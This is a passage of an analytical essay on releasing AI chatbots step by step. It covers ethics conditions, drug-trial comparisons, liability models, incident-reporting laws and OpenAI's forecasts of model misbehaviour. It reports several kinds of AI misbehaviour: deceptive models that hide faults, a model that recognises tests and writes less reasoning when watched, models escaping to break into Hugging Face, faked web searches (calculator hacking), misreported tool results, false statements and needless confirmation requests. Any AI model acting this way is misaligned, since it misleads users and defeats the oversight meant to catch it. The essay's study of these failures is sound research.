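| 1. No other reasonable way to gain the knowledge | Partly met: companies test first, but miss some faults that they could have found |
| 2. Monitoring, with respect for privacy | Largely met, though companies can search only some conversations |
| 3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | Able within a day or so; willingness varies |
| 4. Reasonable containment of risks | Partly met, through safety classifiers and limits on use |
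| 5. Deliberate scaling up | Weakly met: stages may last only days |
| 6. Flexibility and no lock-in | Easy to change at first, harder once schools and firms rely on it |
| 7. No damage to society's resilience | Unknown |
| 8. Reasonable expectation of social benefit | Met |
| 9. Clear responsibilities | Clear inside the company, unclear between company, customer and state |
| 10. Informed subjects | Partly met: general warnings, seldom notice of a particular test |
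| 11. Approval by democratically legitimate bodies | Not met for individual launches in the US or EU |
| 12. Subjects can influence the experiment | Barely met, through ratings and complaints |
| 13. Subjects can withdraw | Met for users, not for bystanders |
| 14. Protection of vulnerable people | Partly met, through age rules and tests on subjects such as suicide |
| 15. Fair distribution of hazards and benefits | Nobody has to check |
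| 16. Reversible harm, or compensation | The software is reversible, the harm often isn't; compensation usually takes a lawsuit |

A launch best meets the conditions that a company can satisfy by itself, such as monitoring its service and being able to stop, and falls furthest short on those that would give others power over the launch, such as public approval or a say for the people affected. Longer testing by the same company would improve the result in the first row of the table, but not the results for public approval or a say for the people affected.

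Van de Poel's conditions are obligations that a stronger moral reason can override, so a launch that fails one isn't automatically wrong. Developers could fairly argue that no elected body can approve a software update every few weeks, although one could approve the rules companies follow when making updates. Some conditions also conflict with others. Closer monitoring means reading more private conversations. Releasing to a small group limits harm but makes the rarest faults less likely to appear.

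The conditions are rather abstract, and van de Poel later helped turn them into procedures for AI in schools. *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, 2025) recommends that researchers first explore likely effects with the people concerned, then try small prototypes under controlled conditions, and only then run field experiments on representative groups. Researchers would register in advance their reasons for expecting a benefit and their rules for stopping, and look for side effects such as students' growing dependence on the tool.

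On a six-level scale of automation, the proposal recommends gradual testing at the first three levels, where the teacher keeps control, and would require it from the fourth, where the teacher hands over some of the oversight. It shows that a staged and reversible trial can include consent and outside review. However, it relies on ethics committees, which have authority over researchers, but a pupil can open a general-purpose chatbot at home without any committee having considered it.

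### How far the drug comparison goes

Mizrahi's main comparison is with medicine. He writes that if a drug company announced it would sell a medicine with known safety problems so that people could "get a feel" for it, nobody would take it seriously. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) had made a similar point, that Apple could simply launch the first iPhone, while a revolutionary cancer drug would have needed about a decade of trials.

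Drug trials move from a small group of patients to larger ones, and the results of each phase determine whether the next goes ahead. Staged release has a similar structure, but the GPT-4o update of April 2025 went through its last stages in days, and its A/B test mostly measured whether users liked the answers. To run the equivalent of a late-phase trial, a company would have to decide beforehand which harms to look for, then follow the same people for months.

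An A/B test assigns people at random, as a clinical trial does, but without their informed consent. Mizrahi would require companies to test on "a cohort of informed volunteers" in a controlled setting. Such tests could show how the product affects the volunteers, but the volunteers couldn't consent on behalf of other people. The comparison with clinical trials is weakest here because, as van de Poel notes, patients usually bear the risks of a medical experiment individually, whereas a technology can put a whole community at risk.

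Independent review carries over better from drugs to AI. A drug company must convince a regulator before it can sell a drug, while an AI company in the United States or Europe can generally decide for itself that a chatbot is ready. The Observer article points out that China already requires security assessments for certain generative AI services, though with an emphasis on political content and social stability, and that Anthropic has begun to let outside evaluators examine a model before release. Reviewers would struggle to judge whether a chatbot is "safe and effective" because, unlike a drug, it has no single stated use to be judged against. They could still check for specific severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, without claiming to cover every use.

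Drug regulators don't claim to find every problem before approval either. Mizrahi himself mentions the fourth phase of drug trials, which studies long-term effects and a larger population after approval. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a given side effect, the result shows with 95% confidence only that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. Drug makers and AI companies both depend on learning from ordinary use. An AI company can learn faster because the conversations pass through its own computers, but it sees only words, and it usually can't tell whether a user who received bad medical advice followed it.

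The largest difference between a chatbot and a drug is that a developer can change or withdraw hosted software within about a day, while tablets stay in people's cupboards after a recall. This is a good reason to accept shorter trials for a chatbot than for a cancer drug, as long as somebody is watching for harm, but it doesn't help a person who has already acted on the chatbot's advice. It also makes approval less meaningful, because a tablet sold five years later is the same tablet that the regulator examined, while a developer may replace a model within months. Reviewers would have to re-examine substantial changes and let trivial ones pass. The April 2025 update, which OpenAI did not treat as a major launch, suggests that it is hard to tell which changes are substantial.

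### A model of testing and liability

When a developer harms people who have no power over it, economists usually recommend making the developer pay. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) uses a mathematical model to examine whether that, or compulsory testing, would be enough.

In the model, a single developer sells to N households and chooses how novel to make the system. Greater novelty ℓ raises the system's usefulness u(ℓ) but makes its side effects harder to predict. Those effects depend on a random quantity φ, and everyone suffers them, including the developer. If the whole population uses the system, its total benefit is u(ℓ)N² and the harm to each person is φ²N². The benefit grows with the square of N because the system is worth more to each user when others use it. In the first of two periods, the developer can sell to everyone or run a beta test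 on a tiny group, and in this model either choice reveals φ exactly. In the second, the developer sells to everyone or withdraws.

The developer charges users the full value of the system, so its revenue equals the total benefit. It subtracts only the harm that it suffers itself, and therefore keeps selling as long as φ² ≤ u(ℓ). Society has to count the harm to N households and the developer, and is better off only if

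φ² ≤ u(ℓ) / (N + 1).

A developer whose product falls between these two limits profits from doing more harm than good. Suppose a system is worth 100 units in total to its 99 users, and a test shows that it harms each user and the developer by 5 units. The total harm is 500, but the developer earns 100, loses 5 and keeps selling. Compulsory testing has made the developer aware of the harm without preventing it.

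A regulator could refuse to approve a system for sale after a bad test. Guerreiro and colleagues find that this isn't enough either, because the developer ignores most of the harm that even approved systems do, and so would still design systems that are more novel and riskier than is best for society.

Full liability solves the problem in the model. A developer that must pay for all harm to the households makes a profit equal to society's net gain, so it chooses the right degree of novelty, the right amount of testing and the right moment to withdraw. In practice, a company can't pay more than it has. The table continues the example with liability capped at the developer's revenue. In the last column, nobody has run a test yet, and the system has a 1% chance of doing harm of 200 to each person.

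| Liability | Developer's gain if a test has shown harm of 5 each | Expected gain from releasing untested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95, so it sells | 98, so it releases |
| Up to revenue | −5, so it withdraws | 97, so it releases |
| Full | −400, so it withdraws | −100, so it tests first |
| *Society's gain* | *−400* | *−100* |

Under limited liability, a developer pays for harm up to its revenue. This works after a test, because a developer that knows it will lose all its revenue has no reason to sell. Before a test, the liability is too small to deter release. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening would cost society 20,000 units, but the developer would pay only 100, so its expected bill is 1. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore combine limited liability with testing required by the regulator, which gives the best outcome whenever testing is worthwhile. Testing a system that differs little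 from existing ones delays something useful, but they think this loss is small because the test is short compared with the product's life. They also show that society may sometimes want a more novel system than an unregulated developer would build, since society can test it first and withdraw it if things go badly. This is close to the developers' own case for iterative deployment, except that someone else decides when to stop.

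Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles have since changed their minds about liability. Their *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds the assumption that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society. An optimistic developer expects to pay little in damages and releases anyway. In the example, a developer that believes the expected harm is 0.5 each instead of 2 still expects a profit of 50 under full liability. A tax could correct for the optimism if the regulator knew what the developer believed, but developers would then have an incentive to pretend to be pessimistic. The economists now recommend that the regulator first decide between immediate release and a limited test, then use the results to approve or withdraw the system.

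This looks like the approval rule that failed in 2023. The difference is partly that the new basic model assumes the developer has already designed its system and can't respond to the rule by making a riskier one. The revised model treats testing more realistically. Tests may yield no information, they leave some uncertainty, and they may miss effects that emerge only in the long run. The economists cite precedents for limited, supervised trials from financial regulators, in more than 50 cases, and from road-safety agencies that oversee self-driving cars. They also mention Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, which shows that a developer will sometimes limit its own release without being ordered to.

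The same literature offers developers some support. Guerreiro and colleagues cite work by Gans, who finds that faster adoption can be justified when use reveals the harm and release is reversible. Acemoglu and Lensman find reasons to wait, but they assume that knowledge about disasters arrives with time whether or not people adopt the technology. The case for wide release therefore depends largely on how much a developer can learn without it.

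Both versions of the model also leave out part of the critics' complaint. They add up everyone's gains and losses and assume that payments between people can settle how these are distributed. A policy that is best by this measure may still leave the losers uncompensated, which would violate van de Poel's conditions on fairness and compensation.

### What the law requires after release

The European Union's AI Act has obliged providers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2, 2025 to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2, 2026. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, commits them to monitor models after release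 and sets deadlines for a first report:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, including mental health, and for serious harm to property, the environment or fundamental rights.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to inform an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report, starting January 1, 2027.

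California's definition of an incident is much narrower than Europe's. It covers injuries resulting from the theft of a model or loss of control over it, certain cases in which a model deceives its developer, and catastrophes, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would normally fall outside California's definition, while the European code sets a deadline for reporting a death that a model has led to. A separate California law, also in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

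These are mainly duties to monitor models and report to the authorities. None requires a developer to get users' consent or official approval before launching an ordinary chatbot, and the penalties punish noncompliance without compensating people a model has hurt. The state laws may also not last in their present form. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a draft federal bill by Anthropic, leaked in 2026, would have overridden so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing. One critic, Nathan Calvin, thought some of its wording was meant to stop states from blocking dangerous deployments.

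## The objection that some failures cannot be corrected afterwards

Incident reports, damages and rollbacks all come after something has gone wrong. Even someone who is happy for developers to learn from their users can object that correcting mistakes afterwards works only if somebody notices the mistake, the harm is small enough to bear, and the developer can stop it from happening again. A chatbot's wrong date for a battle meets all three conditions, but a model's help in making a dangerous virus may meet none of them.

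### Mistakes that stay out of sight

Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong, change it and try again. John Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argues that if this loop works for AI, humanity will probably survive, so people who worry about extinction should concentrate on the ways it can fail. This is advice about research priorities and doesn't imply that a company should hold back any particular product. But each failure he describes is also a reason why a developer might learn nothing from releasing a model, or learn too late.

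Two cases where failures cannot be corrected afterwards were already well known. After a sudden jump in ability, developers would have only one attempt at designing the first system. A deceptive model would behave well for as long as it needed to, so watching its behaviour would reveal no problem. Wentworth thinks the cycle of finding faults and fixing them can also fail in more ordinary ways. He imagines a software executive who pays developers for every change that reduces the error messages on his dashboard. The developers soon learn to make the software fail silently. The dashboard then shows fewer errors, but customers are no better off, and nobody can fix the remaining problems because they no longer appear.

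He thinks developers do the same to language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and training favours the kind they like. This corrects the faults that the judges notice, but it also favours answers whose faults they overlook. That can happen even in a weak model with no plan to deceive anyone. A company that trains on its users' ratings after each release could therefore receive fewer complaints while some faults remain.

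Wentworth calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" for this reason, which seems too strong, because developers also search conversations for faults that no user reported, and he supports his claim with analogies rather than measurements. He considers the objection that organisations have always hidden their problems and humanity is still here. He answers that people with twentieth-century abilities would have found it hard to wipe out the species even by accident.

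A developer may also fail to ask the right question. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator that fits in a garage. The generator works and he shares the plans online, but he never asked whether the design could be turned into a bomb, which the AI would have told him. Asking an AI which questions matter helps only if people can judge the answer. A medieval lord who had never heard of gunpowder couldn't tell which adviser to believe, the one who warned that a strange powder would explode or the one who called it harmless magic.

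Other mistakes take too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and Wentworth writes that only a large-scale test lasting decades could have revealed the harm. The example counts against long laboratory trials as much as against early release, since neither would have found the problem. It better supports watching a product's effects for many years and being willing to stop selling it.

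Some goals are also hard to measure at all, which limits both trial and error and A/B tests. Wentworth quotes another alignment researcher, Paul Christiano, who observes that trial and error can teach someone to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not to help Bob work out whether he should vote for her.

Wentworth's division between worlds where iteration works and worlds where it fails is rather sharp, though. Feedback can be slow or partial and still useful, and researchers can sometimes get feedback on a problem that otherwise gives none, for instance by planting a fault in a small model and checking whether their methods find it.

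### Large steps between releases

Even a visible mistake can do a lot of damage if the new model differs greatly from the last. Trager thinks iterative deployment suits frequent releases with minor changes, which implies that it is riskier for infrequent releases with major ones. He told Nolan that he was not convinced by OpenAI's argument that one system would have much the same impact as the next.

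Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, objected that gradual rollouts may expose harmful capabilities to the real world "before being fully mitigated". When a developer discovers a dangerous ability through public use, users already have access to it, and some may have found it first. Chaudhry's objection is strongest for abilities the developer could have tested for, because nobody can prepare safeguards against an ability they haven't thought of.

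thezvi adds to his objection about jumps that safety methods will probably stop working just as failures become more dangerous, because greater ability is a cause of both. He still supports releasing models step by step for now, on the condition that developers use the process partly "to figure out when to stop".

### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer can correct a hosted model for all its users, but many developers, especially in China, publish a model's weights (its parameters) for anyone to download. They cannot recall the copies or see how people use them. Users can also remove the model's safeguards, as AE Studio (2026), a company that does alignment research, notes in a press release. thezvi concludes that a developer can responsibly be much bolder with a hosted model because it has better options if something goes wrong.

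The danger of a downloaded model may also grow with time. Mcmurchie (2026) argues in *You can't patch yesterday's AI* that today's safeguards will be trivial to defeat in 2035, while help with a biological weapon will be just as deadly as it is now. He admits that his list of possible disasters is guesswork. His argument is stronger for biology than for hacking, because software companies can repair the flaws that an old model can exploit, but people can't repair their bodies in the same way.

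AE Studio and Anthropic have tried to solve the problem before release. They train a model so that dangerous knowledge, such as advanced virology, sits in separate modules, which the developer removes before publishing the rest. AE Studio reports that the remaining model behaved as though it had never learned the material, even when simulated attackers tried to restore that knowledge through further training. However, AE Studio is describing its own work, and real attackers would have years to keep trying.

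Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the research in July 2026 when he wrote that testing should settle whether open models pose a greater risk. For a downloadable model, that testing has to happen before release and cover what a skilled person could modify the model to do.

### How many failures come before a correction

A rough calculation with invented rates shows how much a smaller release can help. As before, p is the chance that a conversation contains a certain failure, and d the chance that somebody recognises the failure when it happens. On average, 1/d failures happen up to and including the first one that anybody recognises. More failures follow while the developer works on a correction, so the expected total is

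1/d + p × (conversations per day) × (days to correct).

In the earlier example, a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, or about 86 times a day at 6 billion conversations a week. Suppose the developer needs two days to correct it after somebody has recognised it.

| Chance of recognising each failure | Release | Failures until recognition | Time until recognition | Failures during correction | Total |
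|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | All users | 2 | About half an hour | 171 | 173 |
| 1 in 2 | 1% of users | 2 | 2.3 days | 1.7 | About 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | All users | 1,000 | 12 days | 171 | 1,171 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% of users | 1,000 | 3.2 years | 1.7 | About 1,002 |

Releasing to 1% of users first prevents almost all the harm from the conspicuous fault. It hardly changes the total harm from the inconspicuous one, because the number of failures before someone recognises the fault doesn't depend on the size of the release. The smaller release only spreads those failures over about three years, which is longer than any developer would wait. After two weeks, about 12 failures would have happened, with only about a 1% chance that anyone had recognised one. If the developer saw no problem and opened the model to everyone, the remaining failures would happen at the full rate.

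Suppose the failure is a catastrophe. Everybody would notice it, so d is 1 and only one failure happens before recognition, but that one is the disaster. A smaller release can postpone it but cannot reduce the number below one. If the catastrophe happens once in 10 billion conversations, the average wait is about 12 days with all users and more than three years with 1% of them. The delay helps if the developer uses it to find the danger by other means, but not if the plan was to learn from the failure itself.

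The formula leaves out near misses. If smaller failures of the same kind come first, the developer can learn from them, and OpenAI's premise of a continuous world implies that they will. Wentworth's hidden problems are a reason to doubt that these smaller failures will always be noticeable. The formula also assumes that a correction reaches everybody, but it may not reach everyone who has downloaded the model.

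It also treats all users alike. A developer that picks its users can lower p, because a company repairing its own software is less likely to misuse a hacking tool than a random member of the public. The protection from restricting access to dangerous models depends more on who the users are than on how few there are.

### Testing first and choosing the users

Developers largely accept the objection for the gravest dangers, and they usually answer it with if-then commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) sets out. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer delays release, or even development, until certain safeguards are in place. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, consumers must have no easy way to get that help from it. People who disagree about how soon models will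 have such abilities can still agree on the rule.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, even if the company does not plan to release the model. Both rules depend on tests that detect the capability beforehand. Testers are fairly well placed to detect hacking ability because they know what to look for, such as a model breaking into a simulated network. A failure is harder to interpret because a more skilful tester might have got further with the same model.

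Anthropic relied on such evidence in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners instead of the public. The UK government's AI Security Institute had tested the model on a simulated cyber-attack with many steps. Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, which had early access, writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, against two for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. His colleagues fixed 271 bugs found with the model in a single release of Mozilla's Firefox browser. By late May, Anthropic had counted 1,596 reported flaws in 281 open-source projects, of which maintainers had repaired 97.

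Krikorian argues from these figures that locking such models down leaves everyone less safe, because the people who maintain software need them. He was protesting a government order that later cut off Anthropic's strongest models, not the restricted launch. His numbers also support the restricted launch. Most of the flaws could not be used in an attack as they stood, but about 94% of them were still unfixed, and a public release would have given attackers the same means of finding them. He acknowledges that the limit in both cases was how fast people could make repairs.

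Amodei later said that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches quotes the remark in *Same Song, New Ticker* but doubts much else the company says about its own restraint. Around the start of July, thezvi reported in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that, after the government's intervention, access to Mythos had returned first to more than 100 American institutions, while the public still had to wait.

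OpenAI made a different choice with GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it designated Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it had already paused its largest training run for several weeks. It began releasing Astra on September 3, first to selected organisations and then to paying users. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have the full hacking abilities. Other customers use a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. This approach benefits far more people than Anthropic's did, but it depends much more on nobody finding a way around the refusals.

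Testing was less reassuring about what Astra would do without being asked. In one of OpenAI's own tests of how models behave when they operate a computer, misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% of runs for the previous model to 3.4% for Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. But Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that Astra recognised about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it. When a model can tell that it is being tested, an if-then rule is therefore harder to apply to its behaviour than to its capabilities.

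Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 and initially restricted access to it, Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (October 2026). This caution did not delay its other products for long. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Competition is a weak point in all these arrangements. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI changed its framework in 2025 to let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Downloadable models are also catching up. Tom's Hardware cites a September estimate by Mozilla that they were just over four months behind the best closed American models. If the gap is the same for hacking, a restricted launch gives defenders about four months. At the rate of repair in the first weeks of Mythos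 Preview, they would in that time fix only a minority of the flaws already reported.

OpenAI has since tightened its procedure. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by the company's own staff, and another before release to customers.

### What staff can use and the public cannot

Employees may still use a model that their company holds back from customers. In *If it's not safe for the public* (November 2026), Brinton proposes that laboratories should be allowed to use only publicly released models for their own research and development. He used data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to compare the best model available to most Anthropic employees with the company's best public model on each day from late February to late September 2026. The employees' model was ahead by an average of about five points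 on a capability index. Brinton thinks this gap leaves the public ignorant of what AI can do and makes the race between companies worse.

He has a good point about safety as well as openness. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the July break-in at Hugging Face, carried out by models that the public had never used, to a test flight that crashes and hits people who weren't passengers. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, that companies had often not put safeguards on the models they used internally.

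But Brinton's rule would give companies a new reason to release early. A company that wanted to use its best model for research would first have to sell it to everyone, so its managers would be tempted to decide that it was safe. That would be the wrong incentive if the model could do irreversible harm. The rule would need an exception for defenders and safety testers, and it would work well only if someone outside the company judged whether the model was ready.

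In an essay of November 30, 2026, Amodei proposed a delay instead. He announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model (one that goes beyond its existing models) to improve later ones. Work on safety is exempt. He wants Congress to require all leading developers to wait 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend the period. The delay, which he compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, would give people time to study a model before it helped to build its successor. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* adds that Anthropic had postponed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and paused general release of new frontier models.

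If a company produced a new frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait would take up about 11% of the interval, and a 60- to 90-day wait would take up half to three quarters. The shorter wait would leave time for planned tests but not for slow harms to appear. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributes the difference between Amodei's own rule and the one he recommends to pressure from investors and competitors. METR estimates that AI assistance nearly doubled the speed at which Anthropic's models improved, so even a short wait puts a company that accepts it alone at a real disadvantage.

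Outsiders would find it hard to check that a company had waited. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic draws the line between safety work, which is exempt, and work on capabilities. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, which may help if METR can see how staff use a new model. A law would bring in a public agency, but Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, objected that Amodei had said much about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials with power to stop it. Those officials would have less to check under Brinton's rule, since anyone can see whether a model is on sale, but they would still have to find out which models a company's staff were using.

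## Everyday misbehaviour, and predicting it from past conversations

Most of a chatbot's failures are much less dramatic than a break-in or a virus. The model claims to have finished a task it abandoned, or presents a made-up figure as a search result. Such faults are common enough that a developer will have plenty of examples soon after release. If the developer could have found them before release, the argument that nobody can foresee real use does not justify exposing the public to them first.

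OpenAI's main attempt to find such misbehaviour before release is deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues used it to forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the "Thinking" models of the GPT-5 series, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Eleven are replies that OpenAI's rules forbid, such as harassment, help with crimes or encouragement of a user's delusions. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty or evasion. The most common in GPT-5.4 was stating as fact something the model's own reasoning had marked as untrue, which happened in 322 of every 100,000 replies. False claims to be working in the background appeared in about 8 of every 100,000. The figures don't show how many people acted on a false answer, because the researchers counted only replies.

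### Replaying old conversations

Suppose that OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave while the public is still using GPT-5.2. The procedure has five steps.

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and discard the rest. Software has already removed names and other identifying details.
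2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live service.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new fault to their list, write instructions for an automated grader for each fault, and then leave the instructions alone. The share of replies that the grader marks is the forecast.
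5. After release, the same graders read real GPT-5.4 conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The researchers write 5.4 → 5.2 for GPT-5.4 answering GPT-5.2's conversations. They use the rate of a fault c in these answers, r_c(5.4 → 5.2), to forecast its rate in live use, r_c(5.4).

The simulation covers a single reply, so it leaves out how a user reacts to the new model and what happens in later messages. The researchers tried simulating several exchanges and saw no meaningful improvement. That is reassuring for faults that show in one reply, but it provides little evidence about harms that build up over months.

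OpenAI already had a test called Challenging Prompts, made up of requests from real conversations that had made earlier models misbehave. It shows whether a new model handles these requests better, but the rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use can move in the opposite direction. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of bad replies to the difficult prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate of such replies in live use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000. The simulation's estimate also fell, from 26 to 14. Williams and colleagues therefore used the difficult prompts as one baseline for their method. The other baseline assumed that a new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one.

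### How good the forecasts were

Of the 1.3 million conversations, about 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5 had no predecessor in the series, so the researchers forecast the rates of 20 faults for each of the other three models, or 60 rates in all. On a logarithmic scale, the forecasts and the real rates correlated at 0.91. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7.

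The correlation is less impressive than it sounds. In GPT-5.4 the most common fault was more than a hundred times as frequent as the rarest, so a forecast that gets the order roughly right will score well. It can do so without predicting what will change, which is mostly what a developer wants to know.

The researchers tested whether each method could predict if a fault would become more or less common from one model to the next, counting only faults whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For the forbidden content that both methods cover, there were only 13 such cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%), little better than a coin toss. Across all 20 faults the simulation got 84% right. Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4, and the researchers worked out the other nine retrospectively. Three of the difficult prompts'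 six misses were about extremism, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so the test could not predict a direction. Without those three cases, the simulation's lead narrows to 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10.

Nobody knows before release which faults will change by a factor of 1.5 or more, so it is also useful to check how often predicted changes of that size happen. For forbidden content, the published rates include 12 cases in which the simulation predicted such a change. The live rate moved in the predicted direction in ten of them, and by a factor of at least 1.5 in seven. A large predicted change is therefore a good reason to look closer, but its predicted size will often be wrong.

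The simpler rival did better than the difficult prompts. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2 in live use | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 in live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating known falsehoods as fact | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
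| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

GPT-5.4 misreported tool results three times as often as its predecessor, and the simulation predicted this very well. It did badly on the last four faults, where the old rate was the better guess. The simulation was closer than the old rate on 11 of the 20 faults, and both methods had a median error of about 1.5. It was closer on eight of the 11 faults whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on three of the nine that changed less.

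Williams and colleagues had chosen a formal score, the negative log-likelihood, which penalises a forecast according to how surprising it makes the real counts. If a fault's true rate is r, a forecast p costs, per reply,

−[r ln p + (1 − r) ln(1 − p)].

For rare faults, using the simulation's forecast p instead of the old rate b adds a penalty of approximately r ln(b/p) − (b − p), where r is the actual rate after release. For calculator hacking, in cases per 100,000, this is 35.2 × ln(11.0/1.7) − (11.0 − 1.7), or about 56 points against the simulation. Misreported tool results give about 97 points in its favour, and falsehoods stated as fact about 99 against. The total for all 20 faults is about 65 points against, so the simulation did slightly worse than assuming that rates would not change. A statistical test did not support the hypothesis that it was better (p-value 0.66). If its forecast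 for calculator hacking had been as good as the old rate, the total would have been almost even, so the result depends heavily on a few faults.

The old rate can't be used to predict a new fault, because a new fault has no old rate. It also gives no warning of any change, so OpenAI could not have used it to learn that GPT-5.4 would misreport tool results three times as often. Using both methods together takes little effort, and a large difference between their predictions helps a developer decide what to investigate.

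### A forecast with a paper trail

Before GPT-5.4's release, the researchers registered their forecasts and scoring rules with a public repository, so that they couldn't adjust either to fit the results. They then improved the simulator and registered new forecasts on April 20, 2026, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the live rates. The forecasts in the table come from this second round, which was too late to inform the launch decision.

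The first round did less well. In the comparison with the difficult prompts, the probability of getting such a good result by chance was 13% for the forecasts made before release and 0.6% for the revised ones. The researchers later found a programming error that had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were. Correcting it raised the figure for the revised forecasts to 4.7%, and they no longer count this as confirmation because they had seen the results by then. They also found that they had miscopied the old rate of stated falsehoods as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made the simulation look more accurate than it was. They reported both errors and used the corrected figures.

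They also traced where the forecasts went wrong by having GPT-5.4 answer two sets of past conversations in the simulator, one from its own users and one from GPT-5.2's. Apart from chance, any difference between the rate on its own users' conversations and the live rate must come from the simulator. The difference between the two sets shows the effect of the change in what people asked. The largest errors came mostly from the simulator. With a perfect simulator, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulator generated replies with a different system from the live service, a mismatch they have since fixed. Simulator errors are less worrying than errors from changes in what people ask, since engineers can repair a simulator more easily than they can predict those changes.

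Users' requests had changed less than one might expect, but the rate of the typical fault varied more from week to week while a single model was in use than it did from one model to the next. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions. The researchers had drawn conversations from periods of weeks or months, and concluded that using only the most recent ones would probably have worked better.

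### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking, in which a model does a sum and presents it as a web search, appeared with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. It is the only new kind of misconduct that OpenAI knows of in the ChatGPT conversations it studied. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training through a shortcut its trainers did not intend. The behaviour would matter more if it spread to questions that need a search.

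GPT-5 had not behaved this way, so its conversations did not contain the fault. But when the researchers later had GPT-5.1 answer the same users' messages, the fault appeared often enough for the automated audit to detect it, so Williams and colleagues believe the audit would have caught it before release. An ordinary test would have caught it only if somebody had thought that a model might pretend to search in order to multiply two numbers.

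The evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers already knew about the fault when they ran this audit. They describe it as limited evidence from one fairly common behaviour. One success also does not show how many faults the audit would miss.

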